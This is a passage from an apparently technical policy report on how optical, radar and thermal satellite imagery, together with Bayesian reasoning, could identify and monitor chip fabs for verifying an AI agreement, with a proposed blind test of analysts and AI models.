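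BOE's plant in Hefei should look like a fab at first, because it is a very large closed building with gas, chemical and exhaust equipment around it. CEEDI's account confirms that the Corning glass plant beside it was part of the same development, so an analyst who recognised the glass plant's furnaces and silos would have good reason to call the site a display plant. The account describes nothing else visible from above that would correct an analyst who mistook the glass plant for a utility building.

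Suniva's factory in South Carolina shows how an outline can mislead in the other direction. If it is a single-storey building, it will fill about 576 pixels at 10-metre resolution, more than either of the two SMIC buildings. Its height should distinguish it from a fab. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a 12-metre hall would cast a shadow about two pixels long, while a 41-metre fab would cast one of about seven. Electrek reports the plant's floor area but not its height, so a building permit or a measured shadow would be needed to confirm that it is a low building. The plant isn't due to open until the second quarter of 2027, and an image taken before then may lack the gas tanks and scrubbers that make a finished cell factory resemble a fab.

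### What kind of fab is it?

An analyst who has ruled out display, solar and other cleanroom plants still knows little about the chips a fab makes. No feature of the roof shows which side of the 28-nanometre threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues a fab is on, and even the official plan for Lingang describes the project only as a production line for 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafers.

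Hydrogen tanks are one possible clue, because extreme ultraviolet lithography machines use hydrogen to keep their mirrors clean, and a fab with many of these machines should need a large supply. An analyst would have to recognise the tanks and rule out other processes that use hydrogen, and there may be no tanks to see if the gas arrives by pipe. The clue also fails for some of the most important fabs, which make advanced chips without these machines. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that SMIC was making 7-nanometre-class processors for AI and phones while export controls kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China.

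A fab's status under export controls can change even when its manufacturing process does not. Patel and colleagues describe how the Chinese memory maker CXMT fell under American controls in 2022, when its chips had a "half pitch", a measure of how closely features are packed, of 18 nanometres. The 2023 rules changed how half pitch is calculated, so the same process was no longer restricted. The company also renamed its generation from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19. Even an inspector inside the fab would have had to decide which definition applied, and a satellite image cannot help with that decision.

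Fabs that make logic chips, which compute, are almost as hard to tell from fabs that make memory chips, which store data. Micron's memory fab at Boise and SMIC's contract fabs at Lingang are all wide, closed buildings roughly 40 to 50 metres tall. Some memory chips consist of hundreds of stacked layers, so an unusually large share of the exhaust from a plant making them might come from film deposition. Without a permit showing what each exhaust stack is for, though, the analyst would know only the number and height of the stacks, and would have no reference set of logic and memory fabs to compare them with.

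If an analyst can identify the owner, the name is usually much better evidence of what a plant makes than the building is. Micron, for example, makes memory, and TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs. The name is weakest as evidence when the owner is a new company with unclear backers.

### The bridge between two SMIC fabs

A connection between buildings can also matter more than how either one looks alone. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an enclosed link with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. They argue that the two buildings function as one continuous cleanroom. American rules treated them separately because one made advanced logic chips and was on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The other was said to run only older processes and could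 import equipment much more freely.

If wafers can cross the bridge, a machine bought for the unrestricted building can process wafers from the restricted one. The bridge shows only that this is possible. Patel and colleagues find it hard to believe that it doesn't happen, but they don't present shipping logs or production records.

An analyst with half-metre imagery could probably see such a bridge, since even a link 4 metres wide would span eight pixels. If the bridge is enclosed, the imagery wouldn't show whether it carries wafers, people, pipes or all three. The Lingang plan labels pipe bridges separately from corridors between buildings and reserves space for two corridors that SMIC may add later, but it doesn't specify which corridors, if any, will carry wafers. The April revision cancels some of the planned corridors and adds others. An analyst would want an equipment contract for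 the track, an employee's account or an inspection before calling one of them a wafer bridge.

American regulators have since given the visible link some legal weight. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) explains that a physical connection to a building that makes advanced chips became a "red flag" for exporters. Unless an official advisory opinion resolves the matter, the exporter has to treat the two buildings as a single facility. This approach is well suited to satellite evidence because nobody has to prove what crosses the bridge. An AI agreement could adopt the same presumption, and a declared fab would then have to account for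 every enclosed link to its neighbours.

A builder could respond by leaving out the bridge. Patel and colleagues used satellite images to show that Pengjin, a gallium nitride start-up that was not on the Entity List, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker that was on it. They place both firms in a network controlled by the Chinese technology company Huawei, but that claim rests on their account of the companies' ownership, not on the images. Being close together doesn't establish common control, because firms also cluster in industrial parks for ordinary reasons, such as shared gas supplies and skilled workers. Without a bridge between the two sites, that red flag would not apply to Pengjin. Equipment could still change hands because, as Patel and colleagues note, a supplier can deliver it to a warehouse and the owner can later move it into any fab by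 truck.

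## What radar and thermal images add

Radar can track construction through cloud, and thermal images can help show whether a finished plant is running. But both record features that fabs share with other large plants, so they are more useful for dating and monitoring a suspected fab than for identifying one.

### How a building appears in radar

A radar satellite points its beam to one side of its path and places each echo in the image according to how long it took to return. The top of a wall facing the satellite is closer to it than the base, so the echo from the top returns sooner and the building appears to lean towards the satellite, an effect called layover.

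The size of the shift depends on the building's height h and the incidence angle θ, which is the angle between the beam and the vertical. Raising a point by h shortens its distance to the satellite by h × cos θ. Moving a point along the ground towards the satellite by d shortens the distance by d × sin θ. Both points land in the same place in the image when these two amounts are equal, so the displacement is

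d = h × cot θ

At an incidence angle of 35 degrees, the top of a 40-metre building shifts by about 57 metres in a radar image. An analyst can measure this shift and calculate the building's height from it. A one-pixel error changes the calculated height by 0.7 metres with 1-metre pixels and by 7 metres with 10-metre pixels.

On the far side, the building blocks the beam and leaves a dark strip of length h × tan θ. This radar shadow gives a second estimate of the height and, unlike a shadow in sunlight, is available at night. The table applies both formulas at 35 degrees. The solar hall and warehouse heights are estimates, and the display plant's height is the upper limit inferred from its boiler stack.

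| Building | Height, m | Layover, m | Radar shadow, m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cell hall | 12 | 17 | 8 |
| Prologis warehouse | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| SMIC Lingang, tallest building | 44.7 | 64 | 31 |
| Beijing display plant | up to 45 | 64 | 32 |
| Micron Boise fab | 49 | 70 | 34 |

Like heights from sunlit shadows, these separate a modern fab from a warehouse or a solar cell hall but not from a display plant.

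A bright line in a radar image usually marks the foot of a wall. Part of the radar pulse hits the ground, bounces onto the wall and returns to the satellite. Each of these paths is as long as the direct path to the foot of the wall and back, so the echoes from the whole wall add up along its base in the image. The line is strong only if the wall roughly faces the satellite. A wall at an angle sends most of the echo elsewhere, so the same building can look quite different in images taken from two directions.

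A plain flat roof is usually dark because it acts like a mirror and reflects the pulse away. Metal ducts, frames and scrubbers are bright because their surfaces meet at right angles and send the pulse straight back. For an ideal metal corner with three triangular faces, the strength of the echo, expressed as an area, is

σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

where a is the length of the edges that meet at the corner and λ the radar's wavelength. With edges of half a metre and a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, σ is about 270 square metres. A square metre of rough ground might give 0.1. Real ducts are far from ideal corners, but even a much weaker reflector would stand out from the roof around it. Upright metal tanks are also bright, and from any direction, because some part of a curved wall always faces the satellite.

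An analyst should expect a fab's roof to show many bright points in a radar image, but so would the roof of a car plant with a paint shop or a data centre with rooftop chillers. Enclosing the equipment would hide how the stacks are arranged, though a metal enclosure would also appear bright.

Air separation columns may be easier to find in a radar image than in an optical image taken from directly overhead. At an incidence angle of 35 degrees, one of the 51.8-metre columns planned at Clay would appear as a streak about 74 metres long, pointing towards the satellite. Layover can also make the image of a tall fab cover a chemical store or pipe bridge on the side nearest the satellite, and the analyst would need another image from the opposite direction to see it.

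### Dating construction under cloud

Radar satellites record the phase of each echo, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which it returns, as well as its strength. If a satellite passes twice through almost the same position, a program can compare the two sets of echoes in a small patch of the image. The measure of similarity is coherence:

γ = |Σ s₁s₂*| / √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are complex numbers that represent the strength and phase of the echoes on the two dates, and the asterisk reverses the sign of the phase. A value near 1 means the surface has hardly changed, while a value near 0 means the phases are no longer consistently related.

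Coherence is sensitive to small movements. The European Sentinel-1 satellites, whose images are free, use a wavelength of about 5.6 centimetres. Moving a reflector 1.4 centimetres towards the satellite shortens the round trip by 2.8 centimetres, which shifts the phase by half a cycle. Digging, pouring concrete and moving stacks of steel disturb a surface by more than 1.4 centimetres.

Coherence should change in a recognisable sequence as a site is built. A field of crops has low coherence for much of the year because leaves grow and move. Cleared ground can have high coherence while the machines are idle, but loses it when they return. Once the building has a roof, coherence should rise and stay high, except where crews are still installing equipment on top.

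Each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its track every 12 days, so a loss of coherence can date the start of work to within about 12 days in any weather. In a wet season when only 5 per cent of optical images are clear, an analyst who gets one every five days would wait 100 days on average for a clear one.

Rain, snow, ploughing and harvesting can also destroy coherence, so a single drop is weak evidence of construction. A loss that lasts for months within a fixed, fab-sized outline, while surrounding roads and roofs stay coherent, is much stronger evidence.

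Radar can also show steelwork. The roof trusses that Charlton described stand about 10 metres apart, so sub-metre commercial radar could show them as a row of bright lines if they lie across the beam. They would mostly merge in Sentinel-1 images, which resolve roughly 5 by 20 metres. A waffle slab is harder to identify. Its openings might reflect radar strongly, like rows of small corners, but reinforcing bars and formwork are bright too, so radar is a poor substitute for a clear photograph of the grid.

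Once a factory is built, high-resolution radar images can show how many cars are parked there at three in the morning, a sign of shift work that daylight images can't provide.

Four more Earth-observing radar satellites launched on 4 December, according to Wall (2026) in *SpaceX launches 4 Earth-observing radar satellites, and 1 mystery spacecraft, to orbit*. Two of the satellites are MDA Space's Chorus pair, according to CBS News' *SpaceX launches 5 satellites, including 2 Canadian Earth observation stations* (2026). New satellites normally need weeks or months of checks before regular service.

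*Nuclear surveillance from space* (Physics Today, 2022) shows a composite image of North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex that Steven De La Fuente, a graduate researcher, made from two sets of Sentinel-1 radar data and Planet's near-infrared images. The same combination would work for a suspected fab. Radar would provide dates and heights, and optical images would identify the equipment. Radar alone would not reveal the building's purpose, because a tank gives much the same echo whether it holds nitrogen or diesel.

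### What a thermal pixel measures

Thermal sensors work in two infrared bands, 3 to 5 and 8 to 14 micrometres, that pass through clear air with little absorption (eoPortal, *Thermal imaging*), but cloud blocks both.

The sensor doesn't measure temperature directly. USGS's *Thermal Infrared Remote Sensing at Yellowstone 201*, a guide from the US Geological Survey, describes the measurement as a flow of energy from a given area at certain wavelengths. Across all wavelengths, a surface emits

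M = ε × σ × T⁴

per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and ε is its emissivity. Emissivity runs from 0 to 1 and describes how efficiently the surface radiates. Concrete and most paints are above 0.9, while bare shiny metal can be below 0.2.

A small error in the assumed emissivity can noticeably change a temperature estimate. If an analyst assumes 0.95 for a roof at 290 K (17 °C) whose true emissivity is 0.90, the estimate will be about 4 K too low, ignoring radiation that the roof reflects from the sky. Bare metal has a low emissivity, so a warm metal duct can look cold.

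Thermal images also show the temperature of only the outer surface. A well-insulated roof might lose 0.2 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, or 4 watts per square metre when it is 22 °C inside and 2 °C outside. If the outside air and sky carry away 15 watts per square metre for each degree the surface warms, the roof's surface is less than 0.3 °C warmer than it would be above an unheated building. An old factory roofed with a single sheet of steel might lose 100 watts per square metre, which would make its roof nearly 7 °C warmer, so it could look far hotter than a fab that uses many times as much energy.

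Most of a fab's heat therefore has to be found at its cooling towers and exhausts, and these are small compared with a Landsat pixel. If a warm object covers only part of a pixel, the sensor records a mixture. For modest temperature differences, the pixel warms by approximately

pixel warming = object's extra temperature × object's area / pixel's area

An exhaust area of 100 square metres that is 20 K warmer than its surroundings raises the temperature of a 100-metre pixel by only 0.2 K, because it covers a hundredth of the pixel. Temperature differences between sunlit asphalt, grass and pale roofing can be many times larger. A 3.5-metre pixel covers about 12 square metres, so the same exhaust area is equivalent to eight pixels, and at least one of them should show nearly the full 20 K.

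A single acid stack at Clay would be hard to find even then. Its opening covers about 1.3 square metres, so at 20 K above its surroundings it would raise the temperature measured in a 3.5-metre pixel by about 2 K and in a Landsat pixel by 0.0025 K.

The cooling towers are a better target. The 105 modelled outlets for each fab's utility building have a total area of about 2,800 square metres. If they were 10 K warmer than the rest of the roof, they would raise the building's average temperature by 0.7 K across roughly four Landsat pixels. But much of the heat would leave as water vapour and do little to warm the surfaces the sensor measures.

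### Landsat and the commercial thermal satellites

Landsat's thermal images are free and go back decades, and each covers an area about 185 kilometres across. But their pixels are larger than most of the equipment an analyst needs to see, and the satellites usually pass in daylight. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) describes a Landsat image in which a walled triangle of sand at an American naval base looks much like the uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, because the sun has heated the sand.

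The sand was probably about equally warm throughout, although the triangle seems to have a hot centre. Software created that effect by adding intermediate values when it resampled the coarse pixels into a smoother picture. Landsat thermal data are usually resampled too, onto a 30-metre grid. The Boise fab would fill about 124 of those grid cells, but they would represent only about 11 original pixels.

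The British company SatVu launched HotSat-1, the first commercial satellite to take high-resolution thermal images, in June 2023. The European Space Agency's page *About HotSat-1* gives the satellite's pixel size as 3.5 metres from overhead and up to 6.8 metres at an angle. It could detect temperature differences of about 2 K, by day or night, and return to the same place every one or two days. It failed in December 2023.

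Its successor, HotSat-2, went into orbit in March 2026, according to SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite*, and entered commercial service in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). A third satellite, HotSat-3, has begun to return images, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (7 December 2026).

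Other companies are following. The first image from constellr's satellite shows the temperatures of individual buildings in Tokyo at night, according to ESA's *SkyBee-1’s First Satellite Image*. Hydrosat is further behind and has yet to develop its high-resolution imaging (Faleti, 2026, *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs*).

These satellites are suited to checking known sites. One HotSat-1 scene covers 16 square kilometres, easily enough to hold the whole Clay campus. The satellite could take 200 scenes a day, covering 3,200 square kilometres, so imaging a country of one million square kilometres once would take 313 days, even without cloud.

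SatVu's best publicised result so far is from an oil refinery. The company says in *First light, real insight* (2026) that HotSat-2 imaged activity at a Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. A refinery is a much easier thermal target than a fab because it has furnaces and often flares.

### What heat showed at Yongbyon

No thermal study of a working fab appears to be public. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-backed air-quality team, examined a data centre in Atlanta with Landsat 8, but one site can't show how data centres differ from other buildings. Nuclear plants are the most informative comparison because analysts have other evidence of what was running.

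*Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies' Beyond Parallel project, used 29 Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024. The analysts adjusted surface temperatures for the season and compared hot spots with reports by United Nations experts and others on which facilities were operating.

Yongbyon's centrifuge plant is the closest match to a fab, because it is an enclosed building whose machines run continuously on electricity. The UN experts assessed that it operated without a break from at least February 2022 to February 2024. Beyond Parallel rated the plant's heat pattern in 24 of those 25 months, as strong in 11 and weak or absent in 13. An analyst who took a weak or absent pattern to mean a shutdown would have been wrong in more than half of the rated months.

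None of the study's eight winter months (December to February) had a strong pattern at the centrifuge plant, even though heat from indoors should stand out more against cold ground. Sunlight on the plant's dark roofs may therefore explain some of the strong patterns in warmer months.

Results were better for the reactors. Beyond Parallel found no strong pattern when they were known to be off, and concluded that a strong pattern makes operation likely. But it describes only three interruptions, and a method with a 63 per cent false-alarm rate would still have about a one in 20 chance of giving no false alarms in all three. The study also missed the heat of a running reactor in several months, which its analysts attribute mainly to Landsat's limited sensitivity.

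Sharper HotSat-1 images from late 2023 showed heat from both reactors and warmer water leaving a pumping station, according to SatVu's *Use case* (2024). 38 North, a publication on North Korea, used the images as evidence of increased activity. Its *Checks and Balances* (2016) had argued that combining thermal and optical images can help prevent deception.

Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes how working imagery analysts and student researchers compared thermal images with optical ones and open-source research in a teaching setting, looking for subtle signs of nuclear weapons work. They concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was now probably operating. Optical images from January 2024 support this, showing water flowing from the light-water reactor's discharge pipe.

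Stanford's summary doesn't give the number of sites or the error rate, or compare the results with those of a group that lacked thermal images. The experiment suggests that trained analysts can use such images, but it doesn't measure how much the images improve their judgement. A test on fabs would need to include running, idle and unfinished plants, without telling the analysts which were which.

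North Korea may since have learned to hide the heat. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reports that the older reactor's building has shown no outward heat since a renovation in summer 2025, although cooling water still flows into the river. In some readings the building was colder than the river. Daily NK thinks thermal cladding is the most likely explanation. Shiny metal with low emissivity could produce a similar reading.

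A fab's owner could insulate the building in the same way, but the cooling system would still have to get rid of the heat. Wasil and colleagues describe heat from computing hardware as difficult to mask, though they also list pumping it into a large body of water as a way to conceal a data centre. Putting the Boise fab's average of 425 megawatts into a river that carries 100 cubic metres a second would warm the river by about 1 K. That is hard to see once the water has mixed, but the water near the outlet would be warmer. A similar warm stretch of river helped reveal the reactors at Yongbyon.

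### Telling a running fab from a running look-alike

An analyst who wants to know whether a plant runs around the clock should compare the temperature of its cooling equipment with that of a nearby unheated building's roof, on several nights and at a weekend. Subtracting the roof temperature from the equipment temperature removes much of the effect of the weather. The hours just before dawn are best, because roads and concrete release heat absorbed from the sun for much of the night. If 30 per cent of nights are clear and a satellite can photograph the site every night, collecting five usable images would take about 17 nights.

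A building that stayed warm day and night would probably not be an empty shell or an ordinary warehouse, and a factory with one daytime shift should cool down at night. Display plants, data centres and solar cell factories with night shifts would also stay warm. The amount of heat is little help in telling a fab from a data centre, because their electricity use overlaps.

Thermal images may help to rule out very large display plants that have a glass factory next door. The glass furnaces run at well over 1,000 °C, so their flues and the roof above them should be much hotter than anything at a fab. An analyst could recognise the glassworks by this heat even if its silos were hard to see. This is an inference from how the furnaces work.

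Heat also doesn't prove that a fab is producing chips, because the cleanroom's fans and much of its cooling keep running when production pauses. If those systems used half of the plant's power, stopping every process machine would cut the heat by only half. An analyst might notice such a drop in a long series of images, but could also mistake the effect of a cold week for a pause in production.

The radar and thermal entries in the table are judgements based on geometry, satellite specifications and the nuclear cases, because none of these sensors has a published error rate for identifying fabs.

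| Sensor | Detect a new site | Classify it as a fab | Confirm operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical, 10 m | Good in clear weather | Poor; outline and approximate height | Poor |
| Optical, 0.3–0.5 m | Good where someone orders an image | Best available; stacks, tanks and gas columns | Fair; vapour, cars and turning fans |
| Sentinel-1 radar | Good in any weather; dates work to about 12 days | Poor; approximate height | Poor |
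| Commercial radar, under 1 m | Good at chosen places | Limited; height, steelwork and tall columns | Limited; cars at night |
| Landsat thermal, 100 m | Poor | Poor | Limited; a weak signal does not mean a shutdown |
| Commercial thermal, 3.5–7 m | Too little coverage for a national search | Limited; may reveal a display plant's glass furnaces | Best for cooling and power use; cannot confirm chip production |

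## Weighing the evidence and testing the analyst

After measuring a building's shadow, looking for gas columns and checking its heat at night, an analyst has to say how likely it is to be a fab. "Probably a fab" may mean 55 per cent to one reader and 95 per cent to another. Giving a number and the reasoning behind it lets other people check which observations the estimate depends on.

### From observations to a probability

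The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. For a suspected fab it is

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the site is a fab) / P(observation if it is not)

where P means probability. If 80 per cent of fabs have a visible gas yard and 8 per cent of other large industrial buildings do, seeing a gas yard has a ratio of 10. A ratio of 1 means the observation is useless for telling the two apart, and a ratio below 1 counts against a fab.

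The percentages in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Observation | Fabs that have it | Other buildings that have it | Ratio if seen | Ratio if clearly absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas yard | 80% | 8% | 10 | 0.22 |
| Scrubbers | 90% | 18% | 5 | 0.12 |
| Large utility plant | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |

The analyst begins with the prior odds, which describe the site before anyone has looked closely at it. If one large new industrial building in 200 is a fab, as in the earlier example of a national search, the prior odds are 1 to 199. For independent observations, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by each ratio in turn:

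posterior odds = (1/199) × 10 × 5 × 4 = 200/199

Three fairly strong signs have raised the estimated probability from 0.5 per cent to about 50 per cent.

An analyst should count a feature as absent only if the image was good enough to show it. If the gas yard were clearly absent, the same calculation would give about 2 per cent. If cloud hid that part of the site, the analyst should leave the gas yard out of the calculation, and the result would be 9 per cent.

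The probability is also sensitive to the ratios. Halving all three would lower it to 11 per cent, and doubling them would raise it to 89 per cent. An analyst who has only guessed the ratios should report that range instead of a single figure of 50 per cent.

No one appears to have measured such percentages for fabs, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government survey of commercial buildings. It found that 43 per cent of those above about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones. The ratio for seeing cooling towers is therefore at most 2.3 on a large building (1 divided by 0.43, if every fab has them) and at most 33 on a small one. The survey doesn't cover factories, where cooling towers may be even more common. If cooling towers were all the analyst could see of the utility plant, replacing the ratio of 4 with 2.3 would lower the probability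 from 50 to 37 per cent.

### Features that occur together

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among buildings that aren't fabs, those with a gas yard are no more likely to have scrubbers than those without one. This is wrong because a plant with a gas yard usually runs a chemical process, which tends to require scrubbers and a lot of cooling and power.

The national search shows how large the error can be. If the features were independent, about 58 of the 100 fabs and 57 of the 19,900 other large new buildings would have all three, which gives the 50 per cent figure. But if three quarters of the other buildings with gas yards also have scrubbers, and four fifths of the buildings with both have a large utility plant, then about 955 other buildings have all three features. A site with all three then has a 5.7 per cent chance of being a fab, even though the percentages in the table are unchanged.

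The correct calculation counts only what each observation adds to the ones before it. In this example, 90 per cent of fabs with a gas yard have scrubbers, against 75 per cent of other buildings with a gas yard, so the scrubbers' ratio is 1.2 instead of 5. The utility plant's ratio is 1. Multiplying the gas yard's ratio of 10 by 1.2 and 1 gives 12, not 200.

An analyst who lacks these figures should treat the three features as a single sign of heavy processing and look for evidence with a different cause. An old image of a waffle slab would help because few other factories need one. Sales records for chip-making machines would help even more.

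Electricity records do little to distinguish fabs from other sites that draw power continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, paper mills and chemical plants alongside fabs as industrial customers of this kind. Cryptocurrency mines also draw power continuously, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. A record showing a steady load of 100 megawatts would mostly confirm what the analyst had already inferred from the substation.

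An analyst can also count the same evidence twice. If a classifier flagged a site because of its rooftop stacks, the analyst shouldn't multiply by the ratio for stacks again when reviewing it.

### When the alternative is a display plant

A likelihood ratio also depends on what else the site might be. The 8 per cent figure for gas yards averages over warehouses, which almost never have one, and chemical-using factories, which often do. Once the analyst has ruled out warehouses, a gas yard is much weaker evidence of a fab.

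If gas yards, scrubbers and utility plants are equally common at fabs and display plants, each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, and all three together leave the odds of a fab versus a display plant unchanged. The analyst could have raised the probability of "fab" from 0.5 to 50 per cent without learning whether the site makes chips or screens.

A neighbouring glass factory would help to distinguish a display plant from a fab. Suppose that 20 per cent of display plants and 1 per cent of fabs have one next door (again, illustrative figures), and that the two are equally likely at the start. Finding a glass factory lowers the probability that the site is a fab from 50 per cent to just under 5 per cent. Finding none raises it from 50 per cent to only 55 per cent, because most display plants don't have one either.

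The analyst should therefore give a probability for each remaining explanation, such as 45 per cent for a fab, 40 for a display plant and 15 for anything else. A reader can then see which further observation would be worth paying for.

### The dispute over what images are worth

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who have studied the data centre industry, argued that satellite images reveal little about computing capacity. According to FAS's summary of their case, it is hard to determine from an image how many chips a data centre has, what type they are and how much power they use. FAS agrees that images can't show the processors, but argues that analysts can use images to independently check construction and visible equipment, and to make broad estimates of capacity.

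FAS's best example is a count of gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. In 2024, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines. By April 2025, an aerial photograph from a specially commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. FAS thinks a satellite image would also have exposed the violation. The site was already known, the turbines stood outdoors, and the permit set a number to compare them with.

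The evidence on capacity is weaker. FAS inferred from its size that a third substation at Colossus could supply about 150 megawatts, but the local utility had already announced that figure in May, so this was not a blind prediction. Estimates based on the site's cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300.

Since then, researchers have published many more estimates of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia by August 2026. Two of its site pages show why Heim and Pilz's point still holds. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists a Chinese data centre with 221 megawatts of computing equipment and the capacity of 123,000 H100s, an NVIDIA AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* lists an American one with only 133 megawatts but the capacity of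 151,000 H100s, about twice as much per megawatt. Even if an analyst could estimate power perfectly from the cooling equipment, they would therefore remain very uncertain about computing capacity unless they learned which chips were inside.

Heim and Pilz's objection applies even more strongly to fabs. In a data centre, most of the heat comes from the computers, so cooling is a rough guide to their power use. In a fab, much of the cooling serves fans and support equipment, and no public method appears to exist for estimating the number of wafers from it. The type of chip is even harder to determine.

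FAS's argument about construction applies well to fabs, because a waffle slab is more distinctive than the floor of a data hall. Counting exhaust stacks could also work, if the image is sharp, the limit is published and the roof has no enclosures. The air permit application for the first two fabs at Clay lists 80 acid exhaust outlets, so an inspector who counted many extra stacks in those rows would have a specific question to ask.

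FAS largely agrees with the sceptics about finding sites from scratch. It warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to find unless their location is already known, and that a recent sharp image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. Baker and colleagues consider images most useful for finding hidden data centres when inspectors can also visit suspect sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. Their "high" feasibility rating for satellites means only that they know of no major technological obstacle. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

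Fabs are large, which makes them easier to notice but not easier to identify. The smaller of the two SMIC buildings outlined at Lingang covers 40,600 square metres, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data centre with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

### Who runs the plant at Guanlan?

Identifying a building as a fab doesn't establish who controls it. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei had begun operating its own chip plant, one of three neighbouring plants in Guanlan, on the outskirts of Shenzhen. It reported that SiCarrier, which mainly makes chip-manufacturing machines, and SwaySure, a memory-chip company, ran the other two. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, Planet Labs satellite images from 2022 and April 2025 show the complex growing, but the operators'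 names came from people close to the manufacturers and from visits to the site.

Tsai and Li soon gave a different account in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*. (An IDM, or integrated device manufacturer, both designs and makes its chips.) Their sources said the plant identified as Huawei's was probably SwaySure's. They also cite a satellite analysis by the South Korean outlet The Elec, which suggests that SwaySure runs three fabs, one of them reportedly using only Chinese machines from SiCarrier. Satellite images could have shown three buildings, but the operator's name and the origin of the machines must have come from people or documents.

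| Claim about Guanlan | Where it came from | What an image can add |
|---|---|---|
| A large complex has grown there since 2022 | Satellite images | Shows it directly |
| The buildings are chip plants | Human sources and site visits | Outdoor equipment could support it |
| Huawei operates one of them | Human sources and site visits | Almost nothing |
| That plant is probably SwaySure's | Other human sources | Almost nothing |
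| It makes 7-nanometre processors | Press reporting | Almost nothing |

The image would look the same under either account, so its likelihood ratio between them is about 1. More informants may not help much either. One of the insiders quoted by Tsai and Li passes on talk among factory employees that Huawei runs the plants. Like a gas yard and its scrubbers, ten people repeating the same rumour are not independent observations, and they count as closer to one than to ten.

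The accounts may also be less contradictory than they seem. Tsai and Li report that industry insiders regard SwaySure as part of Huawei's network, though the company doesn't publicly acknowledge a link. Their article describes it as wholly owned by a Shenzhen government investment company, but also repeats a 2023 Bloomberg report that Huawei had invested in it. Ownership may have changed, or one of the reports may be wrong. An analyst should give separate probabilities for the legal owner, the day-to-day operator and the company that gets the chips.

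The distinction would matter under an agreement on AI, because Huawei's reported plant makes processors for phones and AI, while SwaySure makes memory. Without a reliable name, the analyst loses the best available clue to what the plant produces.

### A blind test for fabs

A test on real sites could replace the invented ratios with measured ones. The organisers would collect images of fabs and look-alikes from several countries, hide the answers, and ask analysts and AI models for the probability that each site is a fab. The organisers would take the answers from permits, site plans or visits, because answers based on the images would repeat the mistakes the test is meant to find.

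The number of fabs determines how precisely the test can measure recall. For a 95 per cent confidence interval that extends e either side of the result, the number is approximately

n = 1.96² × R × (1 − R) / e²

where R is the recall. A margin of 5 percentage points (e = 0.05) requires these numbers:

| Expected recall | Fabs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 385 |
| 80% | 246 |
| 90% | 139 |
| 95% | 73 |

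The last figure is the least dependable, because an analyst with 95 per cent recall would miss only about four of 73 fabs. In a smaller test, an analyst who recognised all 20 fabs could still have a true recall as low as 86 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the fabs are independent, which copies of one company's design are not. If the test contains m fabs from each owner, and r is the correlation between results for the same owner, the organisers should multiply n by

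1 + (m − 1) × r

With five fabs per owner and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the number of fabs required rises from 139 to 306. With two per owner, it rises to 181. Extra photographs of the same fab, or extra analysts looking at it, don't count toward this number. If ten analysts judge the same 20 fabs, they produce 200 answers, but the sample size is still 20.

A reasonable design would have 200 fabs, at most two per owner, and 600 other sites. Half of the other sites would be a random sample of large industrial buildings, to show how the method would perform in a search. The rest would be display plants, solar cell factories, data centres and other difficult cases. The organisers should report false alarms separately for each type. With only 40 display plants, a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points, but even that estimate would improve on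 what is known now.

Each participant would see a site at ground sample distances of 10, 3, 0.5 and 0.3 metres, in that order, and each time estimate the probability that it is a fab. If the 0.5-metre image raised a participant's estimate from 10 to 40 per cent, the odds rose from 1:9 to 2:3, so the participant gave the new detail a likelihood ratio of 6. Averaging these changes over many sites and comparing them with the correct answers would show how much each step in resolution adds to the coarser images. This avoids multiplying the likelihood ratios of features that occur together.

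The main test should use plants that have been running for at least a year. Smaller tests could use images from two earlier stages, when the floor was exposed and soon after the roof was finished. Splitting the 200 fabs equally among the three stages would leave about 67 in each and widen the margin of error on a recall of 90 per cent to at least 7 percentage points.

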